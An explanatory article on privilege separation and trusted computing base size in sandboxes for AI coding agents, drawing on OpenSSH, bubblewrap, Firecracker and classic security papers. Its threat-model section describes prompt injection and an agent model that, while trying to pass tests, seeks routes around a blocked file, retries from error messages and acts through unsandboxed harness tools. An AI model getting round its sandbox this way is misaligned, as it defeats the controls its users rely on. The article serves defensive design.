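# Privilege separation and trusted computing base size in sandboxes for AI agents

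## What a sandbox for an AI agent has to trust

A coding agent is software that lets a language model work on a programming project by reading files, editing them and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The model composes its commands as it goes along, and often nobody reads them before they run, so both products can confine them in a sandbox, an environment in which a program can reach only certain files, network addresses and system functions. Some of the sandbox's own software has to stay outside it and hold more power than the agent, and if that software fails, the confinement fails. That software, together with the hardware and settings it relies on, is called the trusted computing base, or TCB. "Trusted" means only that a guarantee depends on the component, which may be old, badly written and full of bugs.

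### One test run on a laptop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent changes a file and then runs the project's test suite on the developer's laptop. The laptop holds an SSH key, a secret file that lets the developer log in to servers and push code to repositories. The developer wants a guarantee that the test command cannot read this key.

The model only produces text. The agent runtime is the software around the model that turns this text into actions, and its main program is the harness. The harness reads the model's text, finds a request to run the tests, and passes the command to a launcher. The launcher sets up the sandbox and starts the command inside it. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a small open-source launcher.

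The tests then run as a process, which is a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the disk, memory and network hardware for all processes. To open a file, a process must make a system call to the kernel, which checks whether the process's user account has the right to open it. Tests that the developer's agent starts have the developer's rights, so without a sandbox they can read the key. The root account on Linux and the administrator account on Windows have more rights than ordinary accounts and can read every user's files and change the system itself.

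Containers and virtual machines are two common ways to isolate a program. In a container, the kernel gives a group of processes a private view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs, but they still make system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. A virtual machine runs a second operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware, so hostile code inside it must get through another layer to reach the host.

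### What the key depends on

The processor has to keep each process out of the others' memory and the kernel's. The kernel has to refuse every request for the key file, whichever system call it comes through. Designers of agent sandboxes mostly assume that both will do so. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which presents a Linux sandbox for agent commands, explicitly assumes that the kernel can be trusted and leaves kernel vulnerabilities and side channels (leaks through timing and other traces of a computation) out of scope.

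The launcher has to put every restriction in place before the first instruction of the test suite runs. It must also leave no unintended access behind, such as a file that it opened for its own use and did not close.

Even a perfect launcher only applies the policy file, which sets what the command may reach. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for this feature of Claude Code, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the working directory and below, but it can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. The SSH key is therefore protected only if its directory is among those denied. Claude Code also merges the path lists from several settings files, and a rule that allows reading overrides one that denies it, so one file can allow access to a directory that another denies. An organisation can turn on a setting that ignores every read permission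 except those its administrators wrote.

The sandbox confines a command only if the harness sends it to the launcher. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the command without a sandbox, though a setting turns this into a hard failure. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may also try to rerun it outside, in which case the harness prompts the user for approval. Security then also depends on the user's judgement. Anthropic cites "approval fatigue", the tendency to click "approve" with less and less attention, as a reason for having a sandbox.

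A guarantee that a command cannot read a key is weaker than a guarantee that the agent cannot read it. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, for example, run in the harness, outside the sandbox. According to a University of Vermont support article updated on August 31, 2026, the kernel enforces the sandbox's file rules on shell commands and their child processes, while the Claude Code process itself checks the permission rules for the built-in tools. If a permission rule denies reading the key, Claude Code merges it into the sandbox's configuration, so it also covers shell commands, but a rule set only in the sandbox settings does not stop the built-in reading tool. Anthropic says the per-command sandbox also leaves out hooks and MCP servers (programs that offer the agent extra tools), and suggests running the whole Claude Code process inside an outer sandbox to put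 everything behind one boundary.

The sandbox must also trust the network proxy, though this is less obvious. Claude Code sends the traffic of sandboxed commands through this program, which runs outside the sandbox and refuses connections to unapproved domains. The proxy doesn't guard files, but if it runs under the developer's account it can read the key, and so could the test suite if a flaw let it take control of the proxy. Any outside service that the policy lets a command talk to must be trusted too. Anthropic's example is that letting commands use the local socket of Docker, a container manager, in effect gives them access to the host system.

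### The trusted computing base, guarantee by guarantee

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the TCB as the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as opposed to a much larger amount "that can misbehave without affecting security". It follows that a component belongs to the TCB of a guarantee if the guarantee can fail when that component does the worst thing in its power and everything else works properly. For the guarantee about the SSH key, the TCB includes the hardware, kernel, launcher, policy file, harness and proxy. The purpose of the sandbox is to keep the test suite out of it.

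The trusted computing base (TCB) can include data as well as code. In notes for a University of Wisconsin–Madison lecture, the TCB of an ordinary file system includes the kernel, the file system's configuration data and the password file.

According to Lampson and colleagues, a component outside the TCB of a well-built system can cause the system to deny access that it should have granted, but not to grant access that it should have denied. They call such a system "fail-secure". Claude Code's default of continuing without a sandbox does not meet that standard. Sandlock does better on this point because it refuses to run on a kernel that lacks the features it needs.

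Whether the language model belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB) mostly depends on the guarantee in question, though the literature appears to disagree. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model is a central part of the TCB in many agent systems, and a poor one, because training a model never to do something gives only a statistical assurance. Its example is a guard that correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent, chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who can search for inputs that work will do better. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the model to the user of an operating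 system, an untrusted actor whose requests the runtime must check. The kernel can keep a developer's SSH key from a command whatever the model writes, so that guarantee does not depend on the model. But if the agent may both read the developer's mail and send messages, the guarantee that it will not forward a private message to a stranger does depend on the model, unless another component checks each message.

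The list of trusted components changes if the developer instead wants to be sure that no data leaves the machine during the same test run. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls this confinement, meaning that a borrowed program has access to data but cannot release it. The command may now read the key, so the guarantee no longer depends on the file rule that protected it. If the policy blocks all network access, the proxy doesn't have to be trusted either. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives no network access as the default for commands that Codex runs on a user's machine.

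Once the policy allows connections to some addresses, the proxy becomes the main safeguard, and the sandbox has more to trust. Claude Code's built-in proxy decides by the hostname that the client supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the approved list, and that approving a broad domain such as github.com can give data a way out. Codex checks which address a hostname resolves to before it allows a connection, but OpenAI describes the check as best-effort and advises users who expect hostile name servers to enforce their network rules at a lower layer as well. The sandbox therefore also has to trust the name lookup system and the operators of every approved site. If an agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the sandbox cannot literally promise that no data leaves, because the harness has to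 send parts of the project there to get an answer. It can promise only that data goes nowhere except the approved destinations.

This second list still includes some file rules. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network isolation, because a compromised agent could send SSH keys away if it had no network limits, or escape the sandbox and gain network access if it had no file limits. For example, an agent that can write to the shell's configuration files could add code that later runs with the user's full rights.

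### Attack surface

The size of the TCB measures how much has to be correct, not how much of it an attacker can reach. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For a sandbox, this amounts to the part of the trusted code that the confined program can reach with input of its choosing.

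The size of the trusted computing base (TCB) can differ a good deal from the amount of it that hostile code can reach. A launcher may finish its work and exit before the test suite starts, so a hostile test has little chance to send it anything. The proxy is probably much smaller than the kernel, but it has to parse whatever the tests send it. On Linux, a launcher can use the kernel's seccomp feature to block system calls that a command does not need. The code for those calls is still in the kernel, and therefore in the TCB, but the test suite can no longer exercise it directly. A policy change can just as easily expose more of the TCB, as when somebody allows one more socket to get a build working.

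### The reference monitor, least privilege and economy of mechanism

The classical account of how to build such a trusted computing base comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. The central problem it identified was a malicious user who already has access to the machine and looks for flaws that will give control of the operating system. Operating systems of the time ran with full privilege throughout, so every part had to be correct. Anderson judged that they were virtually impossible to validate at 100,000 instructions or more.

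Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each reference a running program makes to data, programs or devices against what its user may do. An implementation has to meet three requirements:

- it must be tamper-proof, so that no program can alter it;
- it must always be invoked, for the operating system's own references as well as for users' programs;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it and so assure themselves that it is correct.

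Agent software has trouble with all of these requirements. On tampering, Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of the OpenClaw type, which are general-purpose assistants that users extend with third-party add-ons. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so a flaw in the input handling could also compromise the access check. The study excludes coding agents on the ground that they run under tighter control, so the finding does not apply directly to Codex or Claude Code. Codex guards against some tampering by keeping the `.codex` folder, which holds its project settings, read-only even inside a directory that commands may write to. On invocation, Claude Code splits file access between sandboxed commands and built-in tools, so no single mechanism covers every file access. On size, the Linux kernel is far larger than the systems that Anderson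 thought too large to validate, though how much larger depends on what one counts, and every sandbox that relies on the kernel inherits the problem.

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms three years after Anderson. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. They argue that normal use does not reveal mistakes that open unwanted access paths, because normal users do not try those paths. Only techniques such as line-by-line inspection will find these mistakes, and such techniques require a small design. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs an auditor must examine when investigating possible misuse of a privilege. Least privilege is the reason for splitting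 a sandbox's powerful part into a small privileged monitor and a worker without special rights.

A third principle from the same list, fail-safe defaults, applies to the SSH key. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted access decisions to start from no access and add permissions. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which the user soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been blocked, possibly for years. Claude Code uses a list of prohibitions as its default for reading files. This is convenient because compilers and test tools read files from all over a system, but it doesn't protect a credential that a developer keeps in an unusual place. Wang and Zheng take the stricter view that a sandbox on a developer's machine must deny access to the rest of the home directory by default.

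### Whom the sandbox has to withstand

*3 key considerations for your trusted compute base*, an article on Opensource.com, points out that working out a TCB is of little use without a threat model. For a coding agent, the threats come from three sources.

Hostile instructions can arrive in anything the agent reads, such as a web page, a bug report, a source code comment or the output of a tool. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A model cannot reliably tell such text from the material it needs for its task. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that users often want an agent to follow new instructions, since it learns how to use a tool by reading its documentation. They collect eleven real attacks on agent products, including Cursor, Devin and Claude Code, and stress that the attackers needed no sophisticated technical tools. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that sandboxing one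 process offers limited protection, because the danger is greatest when a single context combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, and a legitimate step of the agent's work often needs all three. They propose splitting the task into stages, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access.

A malicious package can steal keys without any help from the model. A test suite loads dozens or hundreds of libraries written by strangers, and any of them can contain code that searches for keys. Developers faced this danger before agents existed, but agents install packages faster and with less thought from anyone. Add-ons for agents have the same weakness. Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 report in which the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons.

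The model itself may break the rules, even if it is not hostile. A model trying to get tests to pass may look for another way to reach a blocked file. Wang and Zheng's threat model centers on code and data that an attacker has influenced, and does not treat this case separately. Anderson's malicious user, who is inside the system and has a full ability to program it, is a closer fit. A system call from a misbehaving model's script looks the same to the kernel as one from a malicious package. But the model is harder to defend against, because it receives each error message and can adjust its next attempt, whereas a package's author writes the code in advance, usually without knowing the machine. The model can also act through the harness's own tools, outside the sandbox, and it writes the requests that the developer has to approve. An Anthropic security page notes that, without the sandbox,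 a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

### Why an agent is unlike one known application

Sandboxes for ordinary applications depend on someone knowing what the application does. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of Android, where a developer builds an app for a fixed purpose and declares the permissions it needs, and others can examine its code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed program to examine. The permissions it should have depend on a request, such as "comment on issue 745 that we're done", and change with the next one.

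The permissions an agent needs also change within a task. Wang and Zheng describe an agent that installs a project's packages and then runs its tests. The installation needs network access and write access to the package directory, but the tests should have neither. A single fixed policy would either break the installation or give the tests too much access. Filtering commands by name does not help either, because hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or write its own version.

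Wang and Zheng report that a single task may start commands dozens of times a minute, so a person cannot review each one carefully, and the sandbox's startup time begins to matter. In their comparison, a rootless Docker container took about 300 milliseconds to start and Sandlock took about 6. A 300-millisecond delay is trivial for a server that runs for weeks but irritating for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds, which pushes designers towards lightweight sandboxes that share the developer's kernel.

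Their own solution is to tighten the policy while the command runs. A supervisor, a process outside the sandbox that decides on some of the command's requests, can withdraw network access when the test runner starts. This gets closer to least privilege than any fixed policy could. But the supervisor is a trusted program that handles requests from an untrusted one for as long as the command runs, and a flaw in the supervisor would expose the SSH key again.

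## How privilege separation works

Many internet servers had the supervisor's problem long before coding agents existed, because they need special rights and must answer requests from strangers. The usual remedy is privilege separation, which divides a program into processes with different rights, so an attacker who takes over the process exposed to hostile input gains only that process's rights.

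OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to remote machines, is a well-documented case. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman divided its server, and *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003) describes how they did it and what the division achieved.

Before the change, the server kept root privileges throughout every connection. It needed them to use the host key, the secret that proves its identity, and to check passwords, create terminals and start a shell under the user's account. The same process parsed all incoming network data, including data from people who had not logged in, so a single bug in the packet parser could give a stranger root. Provos and colleagues argue that a sandbox around the whole server would not have solved this, because the permissions the server needs depend on who has logged in, which only the server can determine. The sandbox would have to permit everything that any logged-in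 user might need, even when an attacker controlled the server.

### From connection to login

The divided server has a small monitor process with root rights and an unprivileged worker process, which Provos and colleagues call the "slave". A listener process, which also runs as root, waits for connections. For each new connection it forks, meaning that the kernel copies the running process, and the copy becomes the monitor for that connection. The monitor creates a pair of connected sockets, which form a private channel between two processes. It then forks again to create the worker, which inherits one end of the channel.

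The worker starts with root rights and gives them up immediately, before it reads anything from the network. It first makes an empty directory the root of its file system, so that it can no longer name any file outside it, and then switches to a user and group ID that nothing else on the machine uses. It must take these steps in this order because Unix lets only root change a process's root directory. The worker then does all the parsing, decompression and decryption.

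When the worker needs an operation that requires root privileges, it sends the monitor a message that starts with a 32-bit length and an 8-bit request type. The monitor looks up the type in a table, where each entry lists the function that handles the request and when the worker may send it. At first, the worker may request only the key exchange parameters and one signature. After the key exchange, it may only submit a user name. Once the monitor has looked up that name, it accepts login attempts with a password or a public key. After a successful login, a separate table applies for the rest of the session.

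If the worker sends a request out of turn, the monitor terminates. Termination disrupts only one connection, because each monitor serves a single connection, and it gives an attacker who controls the worker very little opportunity to experiment.

### Information, capabilities and a change of identity

Most of the requests are for information. For example, the worker sends a password to the monitor, which checks it against the password database and returns yes or no without exposing the database to the worker.

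Sometimes the worker requests access to a resource rather than an answer, which Provos and colleagues call a capability request. For example, a logged-in user needs a pseudo-terminal, the software equivalent of a screen and keyboard. Creating one means opening a device that belongs to root and changing its owner, so the monitor does this and passes the open terminal to the worker. A Unix process refers to its open files by numbers called file descriptors. The kernel checks a process's rights when it opens a file, and after that the descriptor is enough to use the file. The monitor can send a descriptor to the worker over a socket, and the kernel then adds the open file to the worker's own table. The worker can use that one terminal but still cannot open devices itself.

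Changing the worker's user identity is the hardest request to carry out. After login the worker should run under the user's account, but an unprivileged process cannot switch accounts, and most Unix systems don't let the monitor switch them from outside. The worker therefore packs up its state, sends it to the monitor and exits. This state includes the encryption keys, packet counters, buffered network data and the state of the compression library. The monitor forks a new worker, which switches to the user's account before unpacking most of the state, so that any damage from corrupt data occurs in a process without root privileges.

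### A signature without the key

When a client connects, the server must prove that it is the right machine. Client and server each compute a hash, a short digest of all the values they have exchanged, and the server signs the hash with its host key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key. The worker handles this exchange but doesn't have the host key, so it sends the hash to the monitor, which signs it and returns the signature.

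An attacker who took over a worker holding a copy of the key could impersonate the server from any machine until the administrators replaced the key. If the worker can only request signatures, the attacker gets one signature before login, valid for only one exchange. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Privilege separation in OpenSSH* point out that the attacker could still use that signature to impersonate the server in another connection that is under way. The monitor cannot prevent this by checking the hash it is asked to sign, because the hash does not show whose connection it came from. Future connections use fresh random values, so the signature will not work in them.

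The developer's laptop may well use the same pattern. OpenSSH comes with ssh-agent, a program (unrelated to AI agents) that holds a user's keys and signs on request. A sandboxed test suite that cannot read the key file but can reach ssh-agent's socket can still use the key to log in to servers. In its October 2025 release, OpenSSH moved the socket from `/tmp` to the user's home directory because many restricted programs are allowed to use `/tmp` (OpenSSH, 2026).

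### How much code lost its privileges

After the split, 8,391 of the 25,980 lines that Provos and colleagues counted, or 32.3 per cent, still ran with privileges. About a quarter of OpenSSH's own code remained privileged, and the monitor itself took only 900 lines. The cryptographic library OpenSSL accounted for 4,109 of the privileged lines, more than OpenSSH's own code. Keeping the key away from the worker means that the privileged process must include the code that signs with it. Provos and colleagues estimate that if bugs were spread evenly through the code, about two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker extra privileges.

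They also went through five known flaws and worked out which process would run the faulty code.

| Code with the flaw | Who could gain root without the split | What the attacker gets with the split |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for a known attack, which reads incoming packets | Anyone who could connect | An unprivileged worker |
| Compression library zlib | Possibly anyone who could connect | An unprivileged worker |
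| Challenge-response login | Anyone who could connect | An unprivileged worker |
| Channel code | Any user who had logged in | That user's own rights |
| Passing of tickets for the Kerberos login system | Any user who had logged in | That user's own rights |

The people who built OpenSSH's privilege separation also evaluated it and chose the examples. But some of the flaws were discovered only after they had built it, which makes the result more convincing than a list of already known bugs would be. The zlib flaw was in another project's code, so an audit of OpenSSH's own source would not have found it.

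Provos and colleagues acknowledged that a compromised worker could still use up the machine's memory, open network connections from the server or attack the kernel through system calls. OpenSSH later added a second barrier around the worker, which on Linux is a seccomp filter. According to JFrog's *Examining OpenSSH Sandboxing and Privilege Separation*, the filter permits a short list of system calls, refuses to open files and kills the worker if it tries most other calls, including those for new network connections. Until July 2026, if the server could not install the filter, it logged an error and carried on, much as Claude Code does by default when its sandbox cannot start. OpenSSH now treats this failure as a fatal error.

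The split had almost no effect on speed. On a 1.13 GHz Pentium III laptop, a login with compression took 0.777 seconds with the split and 0.775 without it. Transferring 10 megabytes without compression took 1.994 seconds with the split and 1.989 without it. Both differences are smaller than the stated margin of error. The added delay is small because the worker exchanges only a few messages with the monitor at login, then handles the traffic without sending bulk data through the monitor. A monitor that had to approve every file a command opens could not be expected to add so little delay.

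### Letting a tool make the split

Dividing OpenSSH by hand took people who knew the program well. Brumley and Song (2004), in *Privtrans*, automated most of the work. In the C source, the programmer marks a few variables and functions that involve privileges, such as the variable that holds a private key. The tool then marks any variable that can receive a value from a marked one, and turns each function call that involves marked data into a request to a monitor. It outputs the source code of two programs, the monitor and a worker.

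Brumley and Song tried the tool on five programs and a library, and none needed more than four marks. OpenSSH, which they counted at 98,590 lines, needed two marks, and the tool changed 42 calls in its code. A forgotten mark usually shows up in testing, because the worker attempts an operation without the necessary rights and fails.

The Privtrans monitor keeps the open file and gives the worker a random number instead of a file descriptor. The worker includes this number in later requests. Brumley and Song chose this design because a monitor cannot control what a worker does with a descriptor. They wanted to be able to limit, for instance, how many packets the network tool `ping` may send. But all the data then has to pass through the monitor. The divided `ping` ran 46 per cent slower, largely because each reply required sending a 4-kilobyte block between the processes twice. A small web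 server slowed by only 6 per cent.

Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 211 research projects and 61 systems in real use, and found that the systems in use still rely largely on manual separation. They argue that automating more of the separation makes a tool worse at preventing leaks and misuse, because the tool has less information about what the data means. For example, a tool can detect that a value came from a protected file, but not that a public key is safe to release and a private key is not. In Privtrans, a programmer therefore has to write the function that releases the public key.

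### When a split helps

The operating system has to keep the monitor and the worker in separate protection domains. If the worker could write to the monitor's memory or attach to it as a debugger, an attacker who took over the worker would soon control the monitor as well. On Unix, processes under the same user account can normally interfere with one another, so the worker gets its own user ID. The workers of different connections share that ID, so OpenSSH also relies on a kernel rule that only root may debug or signal a process that has given up root rights. These protections depend on a sound kernel, and Provos and colleagues mention a bug in an OpenBSD system call that had let attackers run code in the kernel. If an agent runtime starts its proxy and a helper under the developer's account with no further restrictions, both processes are in the same protection domain.

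The interface between the domains also has to be narrow, but the number of functions in it is a poor measure of this. For *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (2022), Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues wrote a tool that imitates a hostile component by sending corrupted data across a boundary. They used it at 39 places where one might divide a popular program and found 629 flaws. Only three of the boundaries had none. The number of functions in an interface had almost no correlation with the number of flaws.

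The number of flaws at a boundary depended on the kind of data that crossed it. The boundary between the Apache web server and one of its add-on modules consists of a single function, but it had 71 flaws because the server gives the module a structure with more than 75 fields, many of them pointers into the server's own data. The interface through which programs hand data to the library libxml2 for writing has 47 functions, but it had no flaws because the library passes nothing back to the program. Most of these programs were never designed to distrust their own parts, so the total is weak evidence about a careful design like OpenSSH's. But the tool also found flaws at the boundary between master and worker in the web server Nginx, a split that has been in production for years.

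The privileged side must do the checking itself, because an attacker who controls the worker can make it report that a user has typed the right password. OpenSSH's monitor therefore checks the password. In challenge-response login, where the user has to answer a fresh puzzle, the monitor also creates and stores the puzzle, since a compromised worker could otherwise present an old one with a known answer. The privileged side must also check the order of requests. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (2026) lists calling functions in the wrong order among the ways a malicious component can get past its isolation through a legitimate interface.

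Finally, the two sides should share no secrets and no memory that both can change. If the monitor checks a value in shared memory, the worker can alter it before the monitor uses it. Brumley and Song reject shared memory for passing pointers and have the monitor keep its own copies. OpenSSH, however, used shared memory to carry the compression library's state from the old worker to the new one. With *release 7.4* (2016), its developers disclosed that some compilers could remove a bounds check in the code that managed this memory, which might have let a compromised worker attack the monitor. The code was reachable even when compression before login was turned off, as it had been by default for more than ten years. The developers removed the feature.

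The same release fixed a theoretical leak of host key material into the worker. Forking makes such leaks easy because the new process copies its parent's memory, including any fragment of a key that the parent failed to erase. Using separate programs avoids this. In *Splitting sshd*, Miller (2024) announced the first step in dividing the server into several programs, eventually aiming to put all the privileged code in a different program from the unprivileged code. The code for the login phase has been a separate program since April 2025.

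### The confused deputy

Privilege separation can also fail even when every process stays within its own memory, because the privileged monitor may carry out a well-formed request that it should have refused. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, after Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The same directory contained the billing records. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost.

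Hardy shows that the obvious fixes do not work. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. It could refuse the whole directory, but some customers might have legitimate access to a file there. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which combine the name of a thing with the right to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability they already held for writing to the output file, so the compiler would never have to interpret a file name. Unix file descriptors work similarly.

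OpenSSH's monitor has itself been a confused deputy. Jodeit (2015), in *CVE request*, listed a flaw that let an attacker who had taken over the worker and had valid credentials for the machine impersonate other users. According to Canonical's *CVE 2015 6563*, the monitor accepted an unnecessary user name from the worker during login through PAM, a standard framework for login modules, even though it had already validated one. Jodeit also reported a memory error related to PAM that a compromised worker could reach. These flaws were found twelve years after the paper, in the part of the server that auditors had most reason to read, but an attacker had to break into the worker before using either of them.

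A supervisor that opens files for a sandboxed command is in the same position as the compiler. It runs with the developer's rights, so it can read the developer's SSH key. The command supplies the path, so the supervisor has to check whether the command itself may open that path. If the command instead passes a descriptor for a file it has already opened, the kernel already made that check when the command opened the file.

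### What a split costs

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. They found that this made the old code better organised and easier to audit, because a function needs a clean interface to run in another process. But some of the new code runs as root, including a parser for messages from the worker, the process an attacker is most likely to control. The change is still worthwhile because the worker's messages have a few fixed forms, while network input can be anything. A monitor with a complex, flexible request language would lose much of this advantage.

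Moving state between processes caused more trouble. The compression library treats the whole connection as one stream, so the server cannot restart compression at login. Provos and colleagues therefore wrote the shared-memory code that the OpenSSH developers removed in 2016. Provos's team had considered a design that did not need this code, in which the first worker keeps handling the encrypted traffic and a second one runs the user's shell. They rejected it because every login would take three processes instead of two and more copying of data, though in hindsight the overhead of the third process looks small.

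The code that passes data between the separated processes also needs maintenance. OpenSSH's release notes describe a bug, fixed in April 2025, in which a large enough configuration file could stop the server from accepting any connections, because the code that sent the configuration from one process to another only worked if it fit in a socket's buffer. The July 2026 release tightened the checks on connection state passed between the processes and reworked much of the configuration code so that settings are transferred unchanged.

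## Launchers on Linux and where their privilege comes from

OpenSSH's monitor keeps root rights so that it can log users in. A launcher often needs similar rights to block a program's access to most of the machine. The test suite from the earlier example runs under the developer's ordinary account, but the launcher must first hide the SSH key from it and cut off its network access. Linux has traditionally allowed only root to set up these restrictions.

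The rule exists because programs that run as root rely on fixed file names. For example, `sudo`, which runs commands as root for approved users, reads the list of those users from a file under `/etc`. Mounting means attaching a file system or directory at a chosen place in the file tree. If anyone could mount their own directory over `/etc`, `sudo` would use whatever list that directory contained. The kernel cannot distinguish a user who wants to deceive `sudo` from one who wants to confine a test suite, so it refuses both. It also restricts changes to network settings and user IDs, because a process that could change them freely could intercept other users' traffic or read their files.

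Linux divides root's power into a few dozen separate rights called capabilities, which have little to do with the capabilities Hardy preferred. A launcher mainly needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which covers mounting and many other operations, and CAP_NET_ADMIN, which covers network settings.

### The order of the steps

Bubblewrap, the launcher that Claude Code and Codex use on Linux, first has the kernel create new namespaces. Each namespace gives processes a private view of one kind of resource, and containers are built from them too. According to bubblewrap's documentation, it always creates a new mount namespace and can create others on request for the process list, the network, the host name and other resources. A new network namespace contains only a loopback device, which connects programs on the same machine, so a command in it has no outside connection.

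Next the launcher builds the file tree. It starts with an empty root directory held in memory and attaches the permitted directories with bind mounts, which make an existing directory appear at a second place. For the test suite, it might attach the system's libraries read-only and the project directory with write access. It also creates any files and directories still missing from the new tree. While it does this, the launcher has access to both the host's tree and the new one. It then makes the new tree the root and detaches the host's, so directories it did not attach no longer have a path inside the sandbox.

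The launcher then gives up its capabilities. The `no_new_privs` flag, which a process can set but never clear, stops the command and all its children from regaining rights by starting a program that runs as root. If the caller supplied a seccomp filter, the launcher installs it late, because a strict filter would stop the launcher from mounting filesystems. Finally, it executes the test command, which replaces the launcher's code in that process.

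The launcher permanently loses its privilege once its capabilities are empty and the `no_new_privs` flag is set. Everything it does before then is trusted setup. Restrictions it applies later can't correct a mistake made during setup. For example, a host directory mounted by mistake stays mounted.

### Four sources of privilege

Linux launchers get the rights for this setup in four ways.

| Source | Example | Who can influence code with power over the host | What a flaw in the launcher can give away |
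|---|---|---|---|
| Setuid-root helper | snap-confine, older installations of bubblewrap | Any local user | Root on the host |
| Root daemon | Docker | Anyone who can use its socket, and the authors of the images it runs | Root on the host |
| Unprivileged user namespace | Current bubblewrap | The launcher has no such power | The rights of the user who started it |
| Self-restriction | Landlock with seccomp | The launcher has no such power | The rights of the user who started it |

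A setuid-root helper is an executable whose setuid bit makes the kernel run it as root, no matter which user starts it. That user controls its arguments, environment variables, working directory and inherited open files, so the helper must treat all of these as hostile. Bubblewrap's developers tried to limit the danger by keeping the program small, at about 4,500 lines of C, and leaving features such as sound filtering to unprivileged processes. They contrast this with Firejail, a setuid tool that includes many desktop features. Bubblewrap's setuid helper also kept only a few capabilities and always opened files as the user who had started it, so that users could not read files through it that they had no right to read.

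Docker's daemon (a permanent background program) runs as root and accepts requests through a socket, so a caller cannot tamper with its environment or its open files. But a client can request a container with the host's directories mounted in it, and bubblewrap's documentation calls it "trivial" to turn access to such tools into a root shell. The daemon accepts nearly any request an administrator might want to make, whereas OpenSSH's monitor accepts only a few fixed ones. Docker also has a rootless mode, which relies on user namespaces instead.

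A user namespace gives an ordinary user root-like rights that apply only inside an isolated view of the system. The process may appear to have root's user ID, 0, but the kernel maps it to the user's own ID when checking access to host files. Mounting a false `/etc` in such a view doesn't harm the rest of the machine, because other people's `sudo` commands don't read it. Bubblewrap needs user namespaces unless root starts it, according to Arch Linux's *bwrap* manual.

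According to Bubblewrap's security policy, Bubblewrap without the setuid bit is no longer a boundary between the user and the operating system, because a malicious user could write an equivalent tool. It is therefore no longer in the trusted computing base (TCB) for the guarantee that an ordinary user cannot become root, but it remains in the TCB for the guarantee that the test suite cannot read the key.

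The program that writes bubblewrap's command line is also part of the launcher. Bubblewrap's security policy describes it as a toolkit whose arguments entirely determine the protection, and assigns responsibility to the program that chooses them. For example, a sandboxed application in Flatpak, a system for distributing desktop software, could send input to the terminal that had started it. The bubblewrap project treated this as a Flatpak vulnerability because Flatpak had chosen the arguments. The same reasoning applies to the code in Claude Code or Codex that turns a sandbox policy into arguments.

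With self-restriction, the process about to run the command gives up some of its own access. Landlock lets it specify the files and ports it may still use, and seccomp lets it block system calls. Neither needs root, since a process that can only lose rights is no threat to others. But the kernel requires an unprivileged process to set `no_new_privs` first, because otherwise it could start a setuid program under restrictions the program wasn't written to handle.

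Self-restriction is the only one of the four approaches with no privileged part, but it also does less. A process under Landlock still uses the host's file tree and can see the host's network devices. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock, which takes this approach, requires Linux 6.12 or later. It enforces memory limits through a supervisor, which they concede is weaker against hostile programs than the kernel's control groups.

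### Firecracker's jailer

Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that runs a virtual machine and simulates its devices. It has to handle whatever the guest system sends it for as long as the machine runs. It needs access to a few host devices, but it doesn't need root. Its developers therefore put the privileged setup in a separate program, the jailer, described in *The jailer* (2021). Somebody starts the jailer as root, and it works through roughly these steps:

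1. It checks the paths it was given and the machine's identifier, which may have at most 64 characters.
2. It closes every file it inherited open, except standard input, output and error.
3. It creates a directory for this one machine and copies the Firecracker executable into it.
4. It applies limits on resources such as memory and processor time, then makes the new directory the root of its file system.
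5. It creates the device files that Firecracker needs there, including the one for the kernel's virtualisation feature, and gives them to an unprivileged user.
6. It joins a separate network namespace if the caller named one.
7. It switches to the unprivileged user and executes Firecracker in its own place.

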